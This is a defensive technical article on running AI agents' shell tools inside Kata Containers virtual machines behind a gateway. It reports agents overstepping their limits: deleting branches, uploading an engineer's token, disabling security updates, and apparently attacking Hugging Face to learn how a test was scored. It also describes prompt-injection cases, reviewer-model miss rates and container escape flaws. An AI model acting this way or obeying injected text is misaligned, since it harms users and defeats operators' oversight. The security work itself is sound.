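# Running high-risk AI tool calls in Kata Containers, with a gateway that limits commands and network access

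## Why isolate the code that an AI agent runs?

An AI agent is an AI model that works in a loop. The model selects an action, ordinary software carries it out, and the model uses the result to select the next action. Many agents can run shell commands and programs they have just written, which makes them useful for software development and system administration. It also means that a mistake or a malicious instruction can directly become running code. Kata Containers, an open-source project started in 2017, confines such code in a lightweight virtual machine. A gateway, which is a separate process between the agent and its tools, allows or blocks each action.

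### The agent loop and tool calls

*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge et al., 2026) uses a definition from the programmer Simon Willison: an agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". Its example is a request to put next week's weather forecast into a spreadsheet. The agent runtime, which is the program around the model, first builds a prompt from its standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools, stored facts such as the user's location, and the request. If the model's response contains a tool call, the runtime reads the tool's name and arguments, runs the tool and adds the output to the list of messages. The model then receives the whole list, which now includes the weather data, and produces the next step. The loop ends when the model signals that it has finished or when the loop reaches a step limit.

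A tool call is therefore only text until another program acts on it, and a gateway can step in at that point. Many agents write their calls in the format of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which lets them discover and call tools on separate servers. Anthropic popularised MCP in November 2024, and it has become the de facto standard, according to the US National Security Agency's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026). A sample request published with the protocol's July 2026 version (Model Context Protocol, 2026) has the method "tools/call", the tool name "search" and one argument, the query "otters".

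A shell can run any program it is given, while a search tool of this kind does one thing with a query. The privileges of the process that runs a shell command determine which files the command can read, which passwords and access tokens it can obtain, and which other machines it can connect to. A high-risk tool is one that can run arbitrary code or change things outside the conversation, and access to secrets makes either ability more dangerous. The NSA takes a broader view and advises operators to treat any tool execution through MCP, including database queries, as potentially high-risk. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a narrower concern, that some standing permissions let an agent run anything. When a user switches the company's coding agent to a more autonomous mode, the software therefore drops any standing permission for blanket shell access, script interpreters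 such as Python, and the run commands of package managers.

### Where harmful commands come from

In a prompt injection attack, someone places text in material that an agent reads, and the agent follows it as an instruction. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's CV-scoring model to approve it. In SQL injection, an older attack on databases, a value typed into a web form runs as a command. Engineers fixed this by passing commands and values to the database separately. A language model has no such separation, because it predicts the next token (a fragment of text) from all the text before it, whoever wrote that text. David C concludes that prompt injection may never have a complete fix, and that designers should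 take as their worst case an attacker with direct access to the agent's tools, including any shell.

The hostile text can be in a web page, a log line, a support ticket or a tool's description, which the model reads to decide which tool to call. The NSA describes a demonstration in which researchers connected one client to a trusted WhatsApp server and a malicious MCP server. The malicious server's tool description caused the client to expose the user's messages. The description was harmless at first and changed only after the server's second use, so a review at installation would not have caught the attack.

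Agents also do damage when nobody is attacking them. Anthropic's internal log of such incidents includes agents deleting remote code branches after misreading an instruction, uploading an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster, and trying to change the structure of a production database. The company distinguishes overeager agents, which understand the task but go further than the user would approve, from agents that misjudge what an action will affect, for instance by mistaking a shared resource for a test copy. Willison also treats accidental damage as a separate problem, though he worries more about prompt injection. His ordering seems right for an agent that reads the open web, where an attacker can keep rewriting text until an attack works, but the agent's own mistakes may well be the larger risk if it reads only a company's own code.

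A third source is an agent that pursues its assigned goal by forbidden means. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), co-written with security agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, gives the example of an agent that is told to maximise a system's uptime and disables security updates to avoid reboots. In March 2026 Anthropic wrote that it did not see models pursuing goals of their own in practice. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 700 OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test in July 2026 attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, apparently to learn how the test was scored.

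Anthropic points out that the defence is to block the action, whatever the cause. But the cause affects how strong the block must be. An agent that has made a mistake will often treat a refusal as a correction. An agent that is directed by an attacker, or is pursuing a high score, may look for another way to get the same result, so a control that is good enough for accidents can still fail to stop it.

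### Kernels, containers and virtual machines

A running command is a process on some machine, and the harm it can do depends on how that machine keeps processes apart. The kernel, the core of the operating system, controls the memory, processors, disks and network hardware, which ordinary programs cannot access directly. To open a file or a network connection, a program makes a system call, which is a request to the kernel. The kernel checks the program's permissions before carrying out the request.

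A container is a packaged process with a restricted view of the system. The *Application Container Security Guide* from NIST, the US standards institute, describes containers as operating-system virtualisation combined with software packaging. The kernel gives the process its own view of files, processes and network interfaces, and limits its use of memory and processor time. Operators can also attach a seccomp filter, which restricts the system calls available to a container, according to the documentation of the container platform OKD. But all the containers on a server still make their system calls to the same host kernel, and only that kernel keeps them separate. If a server runs twenty containers, a bug that gives one of them control of the kernel exposes the other nineteen and the host itself.

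In May 2026 the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *High Severity Vulnerability in Linux Kernel* (2026) warned of Copy Fail, a bug that affected almost all Linux distributions with kernels from 2017 onwards. It let an ordinary user become root, the account with full control, and it could let an attacker break out of a container and affect other customers on the same host. Attackers were already exploiting it. The agency classed Copy Fail as a local flaw, meaning that an attacker must first be able to run code on the machine. That requirement is an obstacle on most servers, but an agent with a shell tool removes it, because the tool runs code on the machine and prompt injection lets an outsider choose the code.

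Code in a virtual machine makes its system calls to a guest kernel instead of the host's kernel. The guest kernel is part of a complete operating system, which runs on virtual processors, memory and devices supplied by a host program called the virtual machine monitor. If the code exploits a bug in the guest kernel, it gains control of that virtual machine's kernel only. To reach the host, it needs a further flaw in the virtual machine monitor or in the host's support for virtualisation. Kata Containers runs each pod in its own virtual machine. A pod is one or more containers that run together, and it is the smallest unit of deployment in Kubernetes, the common system for managing containers across many machines.

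Engineers disagree about which agents need isolation. At a panel that Superuser, an OpenInfra community publication, reported on in April 2026, the Kubernetes maintainer Janet Kuo said that agents which run generated code or shell commands need strict sandboxing, while those that only summarise text may be fine in standard containers. Zvonko Kaiser of NVIDIA would sandbox everything that its operator does not fully trust, and he noted that prompt injection or poisoned memory can subvert a summariser too. Both would therefore sandbox agents that use shell tools. The panel preferred virtual machines, as might be expected, since OpenInfra hosts Kata and Kata's founder was a panellist.

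### Assuming that the attacker controls the agent

In *Containing the Autonomous Operator*, Podala Narasimha (2026) states the field's working assumption that "the model is not a security boundary". He argues that training, careful instructions and filters on incoming text make misbehaviour less likely but cannot rule it out, and that attackers can search for the cases where they fail. His threat model therefore assumes that after a successful prompt injection, the attacker chooses every later tool call and its arguments, and each control must still hold. He trusts the host kernel and the container software (as far as the chosen form of isolation justifies it), the gateway, and the policy engines, which are programs that evaluate written rules against a request. He does not trust the model, the agent's own process, the text it retrieves or the code it generates. His paper is an argument about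 design and reports no measured attack rates.

Anthropic's measurements show why a model makes a weak last line of defence. In its autonomous mode, a second model reviews risky actions before they run. That reviewer let through 17% of 52 real overeager actions (about nine) and 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts at exfiltration, which means sending data to someone who should not have it. It wrongly blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary calls. This makes it a useful check on everyday mistakes, but it is weaker against a persistent attacker. The software halts an agent after three refusals in a row. If misses were independent, a hijacked agent that attempted only exfiltration would get an attempt through in about 16% of sessions (1 − 0.943³), and an attacker with ten such sessions would have about an 83% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, so the true figure could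 be higher or lower.

Human approval also has a weakness. Anthropic observes that people stop paying close attention after clicking through enough permission prompts. It also reports that users accept 93% of these prompts, though that figure alone does not prove carelessness, since most of the requests are presumably harmless.

David C recommends that designers focus on deterministic safeguards, meaning ordinary code that applies fixed rules and contains no language model. Fixed rules can also be wrong, but an operator can read and test them, and text in a web page cannot change them. Pirch and colleagues examined four widely used agents and found that all four enforced their limits on file access with the same privileges as the code that handles incoming text. An attacker who takes over such an agent also takes over the check, which is the reason to put the gateway outside the agent.

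Working from this assumption limits the damage a hijacked agent can do, but it does not make the agent's permitted actions safe, because the attacker can do whatever the rules allow. An agent that is allowed to delete customer records remains dangerous however many other controls are in place. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, and David C suggests that a system which cannot tolerate the remaining risk may be a poor use for a language model. Companies that already let agents work on production systems have not taken the agencies' advice, and for them the practical question is how little access each agent needs.

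### Defence in depth and the division of labour

NIST's glossary defines *defense-in-depth* as a strategy of placing varied barriers across multiple layers of an organisation. The usual reason for it, which the Australian Signals Directorate also gives, is to avoid a single point of failure. Whether the layers achieve this depends on what each one is for.

Some layers of isolation guard against the same threat. A seccomp filter and a virtual machine both protect the host kernel from hostile code, so one may hold where the other fails. If each failed against 10% of attacks, and the failures were independent, both would fail against 1%. If the same attacks defeated both, the second layer would add nothing. Other layers guard against different threats. A virtual machine does not stop code from sending a stolen password over an open network connection, and blocking the network does not fix a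 kernel bug. The failure rates of these layers do not multiply, because each layer is the only barrier against its own threat. A design with many layers may therefore have only one that protects against a given attack.

Podala Narasimha's framework has seven technical layers, which include some controls that back up others and some that address separate threats. Its rules inside Kubernetes back up the gateway by forbidding agents to delete workloads, even if an agent bypasses the gateway with a stolen credential. Its sandbox guards against escape, in which sandboxed code gains access to the host or another workload, and its network rules guard against exfiltration.

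Kata and a gateway mostly divide the work in this second way. The sandbox limits what running code can touch. The gateway limits what the agent may request and, together with controls on outbound connections, where data may go. Suppose an agent is fixing a failing test in a software project, and a file in the project contains a hidden instruction to collect passwords and post them to an outside address. The agent writes a script that does so. Inside a Kata virtual machine, the script can read the project's files and anything else the operator has put there, including passwords, but not the host's files or those of other customers. The script can't send the passwords out if there is no permitted route to the outside address.

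Podala Narasimha draws a more general rule from Willison's earlier writing: serious harm usually requires one session to combine untrusted input, access to something sensitive, and a way to communicate outwards or change things. Removing any one of these limits what a successful injection can achieve. A coding agent can hardly avoid untrusted input, so its operator has to limit the other two, and a sandbox without secrets or outside connections greatly reduces both. The sandbox does not help with tools that act on systems outside it. For example, a tool call can set a production service to zero running copies without a kernel bug, stolen password or forbidden connection, and only a rule about the call's arguments will catch it.

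## How does Kata Containers put a container inside a virtual machine?

Kata Containers grew out of Hyper runV and Intel Clear Containers, which Intel launched in 2015 to start containers as lightweight virtual machines, according to Clear Linux's *Intel® Clear Containers* (2017). The OpenStack Foundation's *Kata Containers Project Launches to Build Secure Container Infrastructure* (2017) announced the merged project on 5 December 2017.

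Version 4.0.0 of Kata Containers, released in July 2026, replaced the default runtime, which is the project's central program. The new runtime is written in Rust, a programming language that prevents many memory errors (Vancsa, 2026, *Kata Containers 4.0.0 Brings You a New Rust Runtime*). The older runtime, written in Go, will stay available until at least version 5.0.0, which the project expects in early 2028. Both runtimes perform the steps of starting a pod in the same order.

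### From pod specification to running process

When an agent's shell tool has to run a script in a new pod, Kubernetes chooses a server (a node) for the pod. The kubelet, the Kubernetes program on that node, then reads the pod's specification. The runtimeClassName field in the specification selects the software that will create the containers. The field contains the name of a RuntimeClass, a cluster record that points to an entry in the configuration of the node's container manager. A common container manager is containerd, which downloads images and starts and stops containers. In Kata Containers' sample configuration, the entry "kata-qemu" gives the location of Kata's runtime and of a settings file that selects QEMU as the virtual machine monitor (VMM).

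If the specification has no runtimeClassName, Kubernetes uses the node's default entry, according to Kubernetes' *Runtime Class*. On most clusters the default is runc, the standard program for creating containers, so a pod without a runtimeClassName runs directly on the host kernel and no error appears.

Next, containerd prepares the pod. It creates a network namespace, a separate set of network interfaces and routes, and connects it to the cluster's network, as described in containerd's *Sandbox API*. It then starts a shim, a small program that runs on the host while the pod exists and carries out containerd's requests. For each container, containerd also prepares a directory with the image's files and a configuration file that lists the command to run.

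To start a container, runc sets up namespaces and cgroups (the kernel's limits on processor time and memory), applies a seccomp filter, removes some of root's powers, and runs the command as a process on the host. An ordinary pod also has a pause container, which exists only to keep the pod's shared namespaces in place while other containers start and stop.

Kata's shim starts a VMM instead, and gives it a guest kernel and a guest image. Kata Containers' *Guest assets* describes the kernel as a build of the latest long-term-support version of Linux, trimmed to boot quickly and use little memory. The guest image is a small operating system, by default Ubuntu on x86 servers. It is separate from the container's own image, so a Fedora container can run in a virtual machine that booted from Ubuntu. The guest kernel starts systemd, the usual first process on a Linux machine, and systemd starts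 kata-agent, a daemon that manages the containers and contains no AI. Operators can choose a smaller image based on Alpine Linux, in which kata-agent is the first process. An ordinary container doesn't need this stage because the host kernel is already running.

The shim sends kata-agent, which runs inside the virtual machine, a request to create the container. It does this over vsock, a type of socket that connects a virtual machine to its host without a network address. The next steps resemble runc's. According to the Kata Containers architecture document, kata-agent creates namespaces and cgroups with the guest kernel and starts the script inside them. The vsock channel also carries the script's input and output. When the script ends, kata-agent returns its exit status to the shim, which passes it to containerd and shuts down the virtual machine. None of this traffic uses the pod's network,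 so a pod with no network access can still return a result.

The shim accepts further requests while the pod runs. If the pod has a second container, the shim has kata-agent start it in the existing virtual machine instead of booting another. The whole pod needs only one shim, whereas the first generation of Kata needed two shims for each container plus one more, or seven for a pod of three containers.

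The container inside the virtual machine separates the script from kata-agent and the pod's containers from each other. But these are ordinary containers that share one guest kernel, so a bug in that kernel can expose all of them. This affects where an operator should put a gateway or an egress proxy (a process that allows outbound connections only to listed destinations). Putting the proxy in a different pod from the agent's code keeps it outside that code's virtual machine, so it doesn't share a guest kernel with the code it has to restrict.

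The host can also start any process in the guest by sending a request to kata-agent over the vsock channel. Operators can restrict these requests with a policy, which matters mainly when they do not trust the host.

### How the processor separates guest from host

Intel's VT-x and AMD's AMD-V add a guest mode to the processor. KVM, a part of the Linux kernel, lets ordinary programs use this mode. The VMM sets aside some of its own memory for the guest, defines one or more virtual processors, and calls KVM to run them. The physical processor then switches to guest mode and executes the guest's instructions directly, so most code runs at close to normal speed.

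In guest mode, a kernel has its usual privileges over the virtual machine but none over the host. For example, the guest kernel maintains a page table, which maps the addresses a program uses to what the guest kernel treats as physical memory. The processor then translates those physical addresses again, using a table that KVM controls. An attacker who takes over the guest kernel can rewrite the guest's page table, but KVM's table still contains only the memory that the host assigned to that virtual machine. No entry in the guest's table can therefore lead to the host's memory or to another customer's.

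The same arrangement determines where system calls go. A program makes a system call by executing a special instruction, and the processor then jumps to an address that the kernel stored in a register when it booted. In guest mode, that register contains an address in the guest kernel, whereas under runc it contains one in the host kernel. If a hostile script in the guest opens the system's password file, the guest kernel handles the call and opens the guest's file.

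Some system calls still require work on the host. To read from a disk, for example, the guest kernel writes a request to memory it shares with the host, in a format defined by virtio, a standard for virtual devices, and then signals the host. The processor leaves guest mode, and KVM, the VMM or a helper program handles the request. An attacker in the guest can therefore send data to host software, but only through KVM, the virtual devices and the vsock channel. A bug in any of these could allow an escape, and researchers have found several such bugs. According to its architecture document, Kata also confines the VMM on the host by running it in its own cgroup and a separate network namespace, and under a label from SELinux (a Linux access-control system) if the operator has set one.

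Kata Containers needs hardware virtualisation on the node. Many Kubernetes nodes are virtual machines rented from a cloud provider, which must then support nested virtualisation (running one virtual machine inside another). Microsoft's Azure offers Kata on such machines, using its own Hyper-V hypervisor instead of KVM, according to Agent Sandbox's guide *Enabling Kata Containers on AKS*. The guide includes a test that compares the kernel version printed inside the pod with the node's. Different versions show that the pod isn't running directly on the node's kernel, so the test is a quick way to catch a missing runtimeClassName.

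Red Hat describes another arrangement, peer pods, for clouds without nested virtualisation. The shim has the cloud provider create a separate virtual machine and runs the pod there. Because vsock works only between a virtual machine and its own host, the shim communicates with kata-agent over TCP instead.

### How the container's files reach the guest

With runc, the host's kernel mounts the image's directory as the container's root filesystem, and the process uses those files directly, with a restricted view of the host. According to containerd, a virtual machine cannot mount a host directory this way because the guest runs a separate kernel. Kata can instead share the directory with the guest through virtio-fs or attach the files as a virtual disk.

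Virtio-fs works at the level of files. The shim starts a host program called virtiofsd for each virtual machine. When the script opens a file, the guest kernel sends virtiofsd a request with the file's name, and virtiofsd opens the real file in the shared directory and returns its contents. Virtiofsd therefore has to interpret names, links and permissions supplied by a guest that may be hostile. A bug in virtiofsd could give the guest access to host files outside the shared directory.

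A block device reads and writes numbered blocks, as a physical disk does. The guest kernel interprets the filesystem and works out where each file is, so the host receives only requests such as "read 4 kilobytes starting at block 81,920" and never has to interpret the guest's file names. The guest can still attack the VMM's disk code, but that code has a much simpler job than virtiofsd. The advantage shrinks if the operator later mounts the disk on the host to collect results, because the host kernel must then interpret a filesystem that an attacker may have altered.

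A block device therefore seems safer for an agent's untrusted code. Kata Containers' *Storage* also reports much better performance from devicemapper, a containerd component that supplies each container's files as a block device, than from virtio-fs. The drawback is extra configuration, because containerd's default component, overlayfs, supplies directories instead of block devices, and Kata then uses virtio-fs.

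With either method, if a pod specification mounts a directory from the node, Kata makes that directory available inside the virtual machine as well.

### Choosing a virtual machine monitor

QEMU, Cloud Hypervisor, Firecracker and Dragonball all use KVM when they run under Kata on Linux. They differ mainly in the virtual devices they provide, and each device adds host code that a hostile guest can reach. The comparison below comes from the Kata Containers virtualisation guide.

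| | QEMU | Cloud Hypervisor | Firecracker | Dragonball |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming language | C | Rust | Rust | Rust |
| Shared directories (virtio-fs) | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Devices added while running | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Direct use of physical devices | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Processors and memory added while running | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Processor families | 5 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

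Firecracker gives a guest only a network card, a disk and a vsock connection. This leaves an attacker few devices to attack, but it also makes Firecracker the hardest hypervisor to use with Kubernetes. Because Firecracker lacks virtio-fs, the container's files must come from a block device. Agent Sandbox's *Firecracker Sandbox* warns that a standard containerd installation will fail to create the pod until the operator sets up devicemapper or something similar.

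QEMU is the oldest and most complete of the four. Vancsa mentions it as the choice for passing an NVIDIA graphics processor to a pod, which matters if a tool runs machine-learning code. Cloud Hypervisor offers fewer devices than QEMU. It also puts a seccomp filter on each of its threads, so an attacker who took over one thread could make only the host system calls that thread needs.

Dragonball, the new default, is a library inside Kata's Rust runtime. Alibaba and Ant Group contributed it, and Ant Group now runs its own AI agents on Kata, according to Cloud Native Now's *Rust Rewrite Readies Kata Containers for Agent Sandboxing*. The VMM and the shim are one process, so Kata has less to start and uses less memory. This design probably also weakens security, because an attacker who escapes through one of Dragonball's virtual devices arrives in the process that also manages the pod. QEMU runs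 as a separate process from the shim.

Kata's guide recommends Dragonball for most users. It rates QEMU's isolation as "good" and that of the other three as "excellent", but gives no measurements to support this. For a shell tool that needs no graphics processor, Firecracker is the most attractive on security grounds because its device list is short. Its future in Kata is less clear, because Vancsa's list of VMMs that work with the new runtime omits it, although the guide gives a configuration file for using the two together. An operator who wants Firecracker should check that it works with the new runtime before depending on it, since the alternative is a runtime that the project plans to retire.

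### How gVisor differs

Google's gVisor also places a second kernel between a program and the host, but without a virtual machine. Its kernel, the Sentry, runs as an ordinary process on the host and implements the functions that a program expects from Linux, including memory management, signals and threads.

The Sentry must intercept system calls before they reach the host kernel. gVisor's *Platform Guide* describes two methods. In systrap, a seccomp filter stops each call, and the host kernel sends the calling thread a signal that transfers control to gVisor. The other method uses KVM to switch between the program and the Sentry more efficiently, but still provides no virtual hardware. With either method, the Sentry carries out the call with its own code. For example, when a program requests its process ID, the Sentry returns it from its own records.

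According to gVisor, the Sentry makes some host system calls, but the sandboxed program does not control them. The Sentry cannot open host files, so it passes requests to open them to a companion process called the Gofer, which has slightly more privilege. The Gofer is similar in role to virtiofsd in Kata.

gVisor compares its design to a virtual machine, since each has an inner kernel that belongs to the sandboxed program alone. The difference appears once an attacker controls that inner kernel. From the Sentry, the attacker can make the limited set of host system calls that the Sentry's own seccomp filter permits. From Kata's guest kernel, the attacker can reach KVM and the virtual devices. Either route might contain a bug, and the designs alone do not settle which is safer.

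With systrap, gVisor runs on machines without hardware virtualisation, including most rented ones. But Kata's guest runs real Linux, so programs behave as they would on any Linux machine. Under gVisor, a program that depends on a feature the Sentry lacks will fail. Compatibility matters more for agents, which often install and run unfamiliar software, than for a service whose needs the operator already understands.

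### A hardened pod specification

A virtual machine does not replace the usual container settings. This specification gives an agent's shell tool a Kata virtual machine and very few privileges inside it:

```yaml
apiVersion: v1
kind: Pod
metadata:
  name: shell-tool
spec:
  runtimeClassName: kata-qemu
  automountServiceAccountToken: false
  containers:
  - name: shell
    image: registry.example/shell-tool:1.4
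    securityContext:
      runAsNonRoot: true
      runAsUser: 10001
      readOnlyRootFilesystem: true
      capabilities:
        drop: ["ALL"]
    resources:
      limits:
        memory: 1Gi
        cpu: "1"
    volumeMounts:
    - name: work
      mountPath: /work
  volumes:
  - name: work
    emptyDir: {}
```

The runtimeClassName line selects Kata with QEMU. Some installations use a different name, such as "kata-vm-isolation" on Azure.

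By default, Kubernetes places a service-account token in every pod. The token is a credential for the Kubernetes API, which controls the cluster. A script that read the token could send API requests with the account's permissions, and the virtual machine would not prevent this because the token is valid. Setting `automountServiceAccountToken` to `false` keeps the token out of the pod.

The user settings run the script as user 10001, and Kubernetes will not start the container as root. Dropping all capabilities, the separate permissions that make up root's power, removes abilities such as changing the network configuration. Inside Kata, these settings mainly protect the guest kernel and kata-agent. They add a step before an attacker can attack the virtual devices, many of which only the guest kernel can control. A bug like Copy Fail could let the attacker complete that step if the guest kernel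 has it. The guest kernel comes with Kata, so updating the node's own kernel does not fix the bug there, and operators have to update Kata as well.

A read-only root filesystem stops the script from changing the programs in the image. Otherwise a hijacked agent could replace a common command, such as `ls`, and the altered version would run in later tool calls. Most tools need to write somewhere, so the specification adds an empty directory at /work, which Kubernetes deletes along with the pod. Programs that write temporary files elsewhere will fail until the operator configures them to use /work.

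The resource limits cap the container at one processor and one gibibyte of memory, so a runaway script cannot starve other work on the node. Kata also uses such limits to size the virtual machine. The limits do not cover disk space. According to Kata's documentation, cgroups cannot limit it, but filesystem quotas or devicemapper's limits can.

A safe specification must also leave out dangerous settings, which someone could easily add later. Kubernetes can check specifications before accepting them, and Agent Sandbox's *Secure Sandbox Admission Policy (VAP)* provides ready-made rules for this. It rejects specifications that mount the node's directories, use the node's network, or run privileged containers, and it requires most of the protections above. The rules apply to the main container and to those that run during setup, where an attacker could otherwise hide a privileged container. In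 the project's own tests, Kubernetes accepted a compliant specification and rejected 17 that broke a rule.

Those tests show only that the rules work as written. The policy does not require a read-only root filesystem. Because it requires gVisor, a cluster that uses Kata has to change the runtime rule and two others that direct pods to Google's gVisor nodes. The policy also applies only to Sandbox resources, so anyone with permission to create ordinary pods can avoid it.

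### Creating sandboxes on request

The Sandbox resource comes from Agent Sandbox, a Kubernetes project that creates and manages pods for agents. *Open Collaboration for Secure AI Workloads* (Kaiser, 2025) reports that Google introduced it in November 2025 with support for both gVisor and Kata. Kubernetes' older tools suit services that run many identical copies, but an agent usually needs one workspace of its own, with persistent files and a stable address, and may leave it idle for hours. Agent Sandbox can shut down an idle workspace and later resume it where it stopped (Kubernetes, 2026).

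Saving a workspace's files is a security risk because if a hijacked agent leaves a harmful script in them, the script will still be there when the workspace resumes. Using a new sandbox for each task avoids this, but a new pod takes about a second to start, which can be noticeable when an agent makes many short calls.

Agent Sandbox reduces the delay by starting sandboxes in advance. An administrator writes a SandboxTemplate, which contains a pod specification like the one above, and a SandboxWarmPool, which sets how many copies to keep running. Software that needs a sandbox creates a SandboxClaim, and the project's controller assigns it a sandbox from the pool. The project's Firecracker example keeps two virtual machines ready.

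This division also improves security. If the software serving the agent can create claims but not pods or templates, a hijacked agent can obtain another sandbox but not one with weaker settings. The administrator still has to choose those settings well. Agent Sandbox's *Overview* states that the project leaves isolation to runtimes such as Kata and gVisor, and its introductory example specifies neither. A user who copies that example onto a typical cluster gets a sandbox that shares the node's kernel.

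In the Firecracker example, each sandbox's virtual machine contains a small web server that accepts commands at one address and files at another. An optional router reads an identifier in each request's header and sends the request to the right sandbox. The example has no allowlist for commands, so a gateway has to check each command before it reaches the sandbox.

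## How strong is the virtual-machine boundary?

A gateway can approve a command that turns out to be harmful, such as one that runs project tests containing hidden hostile code. The virtual machine then has to contain that code. Researchers have found ways out of Kata's virtual machines, including one in 2020 and one in 2026. Both exploited flaws in host software that does work for the guest, and neither broke the processor's separation of guest and host.

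### What Kata promises to protect

The Kata Containers threat model aims to prevent an untrusted workload, or the person using it, from controlling the host infrastructure, obtaining information from it or tampering with it. It covers everything on the host and elsewhere in the cluster's infrastructure. The project was already describing its purpose this way by 2021, before agents with shell tools were common, but a script from a hijacked agent fits the document's description of an attacker. Kaiser, speaking about agents at the panel that Superuser covered, also wanted to protect the cluster's other tenants.

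The threat model covers only the layer that Kata adds, not the security of ordinary containers. If a script breaks out of its container and takes over the guest kernel, Kata has still met its objective as long as the host and the cluster are safe. The operator may still consider this a failure, because the guest holds the source code the agent is working on, any credentials the operator has put in the pod, and the pod's other containers.

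Kata's ordinary threat model also requires the workload to trust whoever runs the host, according to a 2021 talk at KVM Forum, a conference for developers of Linux virtualisation. The talk presented confidential computing, in which the processor encrypts the guest's memory and checks its integrity, as an extension for customers who don't trust their cloud provider. Confidential computing protects the guest from the host, so it does little about a hijacked agent.

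Kata's threat model has a less obvious gap around network traffic. It treats the virtual network card only as a device that might contain bugs. It therefore doesn't cover a script that uses the card as intended to delete records from a database elsewhere in the cluster, even though that database may well count as an asset under Kata's definition.

### What an attacker in the guest can reach

An attacker with root in the guest can send any data they like to KVM, the VMM, the programs that implement the virtual devices, virtiofsd and Kata's shim, all of which run on the host.

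Every virtual machine on the server depends on KVM, so a KVM bug could expose all of them, much as a host-kernel bug exposes ordinary containers. But a guest can reach less of the host kernel than an ordinary container can. It can reach mainly the code that runs virtual machines and their devices.

Each virtual device has a driver in the guest and a back end on the host that handles the driver's requests. The back end can run inside the VMM, in a separate host program, or in the host kernel. Kernel back ends can be faster, but according to the threat model, people often see them as riskier because an attacker who exploits one is already in the kernel. A separate program generally needs fewer system calls and privileges than a whole VMM, so an attacker who takes it over gains less.

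By default, Kata with QEMU handles both the network card and the vsock channel in the host kernel. Cloud Hypervisor, Firecracker and Dragonball handle both in ordinary host programs. This difference may be one reason Kata's guide rates QEMU lower for isolation. The project chose the kernel back end for QEMU's network card to improve performance but, according to the threat model, is reconsidering that choice.

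Red Hat reports that developers have hardened most of the popular back ends, including QEMU's and the kernel's, against hostile guests. That should make bugs rarer, but an attacker who uses a remaining bug to take over the VMM gets the powers of the account the VMM runs under. It is worth checking which account that is on a Kata node. According to QEMU's security guide, QEMU must run as an unprivileged user, and running it as root is a "huge security risk". SELinux and AppArmor, another Linux access-control system, can restrict QEMU further.

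An operator can choose to give a guest direct use of a physical device, such as a graphics processor. Such devices can read and write memory without going through the CPU, so a failure to isolate one could expose the memory of the host or another guest. Attackers might also tamper with the device's firmware. The code that adds processors, memory and devices to a running guest is another possible source of bugs. A shell tool that only runs scripts usually needs neither feature.

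The shim is exposed because it sends requests to kata-agent, which runs in the guest, and acts on the results. An attacker with root in the guest can replace kata-agent or interfere with its work, so the shim has to treat every response as potentially hostile.

A guest can also slow its neighbours without exploiting any bug, which is what the pod's resource limits are for.

### Two escapes between a script and the host

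A script has to cross two boundaries to reach the host. It must first leave its container and gain control of the virtual machine (a container-to-guest escape), then use that control to gain access to the host (a guest-to-host escape). Kata has had published flaws of both kinds.

*CVE-2026-24834 Detail*, a February 2026 entry in the US National Vulnerability Database, describes an escape from a container into its guest virtual machine. In Kata versions before 3.27.0, a user of a container running under Cloud Hypervisor could change the guest's filesystem and then run code in the guest as root. The flaw was not known to affect the host or other virtual machines. The entry lists a possible exception for QEMU on 64-bit Arm processors, where QEMU lacked a read-only mode for the relevant memory device. A guest might therefore have been able to alter the image file on the host, and the damage could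 have spread to other virtual machines that later booted from that file.

The flaw came from a performance optimization, as Edera's *CVE-2026-24834* explains. Kata mapped the guest's system image directly into the virtual machine's memory so the guest could read it without going through the hypervisor. Kata relied on the guest kernel to block writes to the image, but the kernel allowed them. Under Cloud Hypervisor, the changes stayed in memory and were lost when the virtual machine restarted.

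According to Edera, an attacker needed the capability to create device files. The hardened pod specification in the previous section drops all capabilities, so it would probably have stopped the attack even on unpatched Kata. This is a good reason to keep the usual container security settings inside a virtual machine.

Kata had fixed a similar flaw in 2020. NVD's *CVE-2020-2023 Detail* describes how a malicious container could access the guest's root filesystem device, run code in the guest and pose as kata-agent. GCVE, another vulnerability database, credits Yuval Avrahami of Palo Alto Networks with the discovery.

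According to the security company Mondoo, CVE-2020-2026 allowed a compromised guest to trick Kata's runtime on the host into mounting a container's files at a location the attacker chose, which could let the attacker run code on the host. Kata fixed the flaw in versions 1.10.5 and 1.11.1. The attacker had to control the guest before Kata created a container in it, which could happen, for example, if the pod ran several containers. Running a shell tool in a single-container pod leaves less opportunity for such attacks.

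In *Escaping Virtualized Containers*, a 2020 talk at the Black Hat security conference, Avrahami explained how to break out of the container and then escape the virtual machine. Cloud Native Now's *Kata Container Security is Good, but There’s an Achilles Heel* also describes how he chained that year's flaws to get from a container to the host. A container-to-guest escape is therefore more serious than it looks on its own, because an attacker can use it as the starting point for escaping the virtual machine.

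The more recent guest-to-host flaw was in Kata's Rust runtime. *CVE-2026-47243* (Bombo, 2026), a May notice from the project's vulnerability team, reported that an attacker with root in the guest could make virtiofsd act outside the directory it was supposed to share. NVD's *CVE-2026-47243 Detail* confirms that this could give the attacker root on the host. Version 3.31.0 fixed the flaw two months before the Rust runtime became the default.

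According to virtiofsd's documentation, which Kata's threat model cites, virtiofsd confines itself to the shared directory and limits its own system calls with seccomp. In the affected configuration, Kata ran virtiofsd as root with both protections disabled. Rust's memory safety could not have prevented this, because the fault was in how Kata started the program. A pod that used block storage and did not run virtiofsd would not have exposed this attack route, which strengthens the case for block storage.

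An installation older than 3.27.0 that combined the Rust runtime, Cloud Hypervisor and virtio-fs may have had both 2026 flaws. If so, a script with the right capability could have escaped its container and reached the host.

Severity scores are a poor guide to which of these flaws matters most when running agents. Edera scores the 2026 container-to-guest flaw, which exposes one pod, at 9.4 out of 10. The guest-to-host flaw exposes the whole server, but NVD lists it at 9.2, partly because the attacker must already have high privileges in the guest. An operator who patched strictly by score would fix the container-to-guest flaw first.

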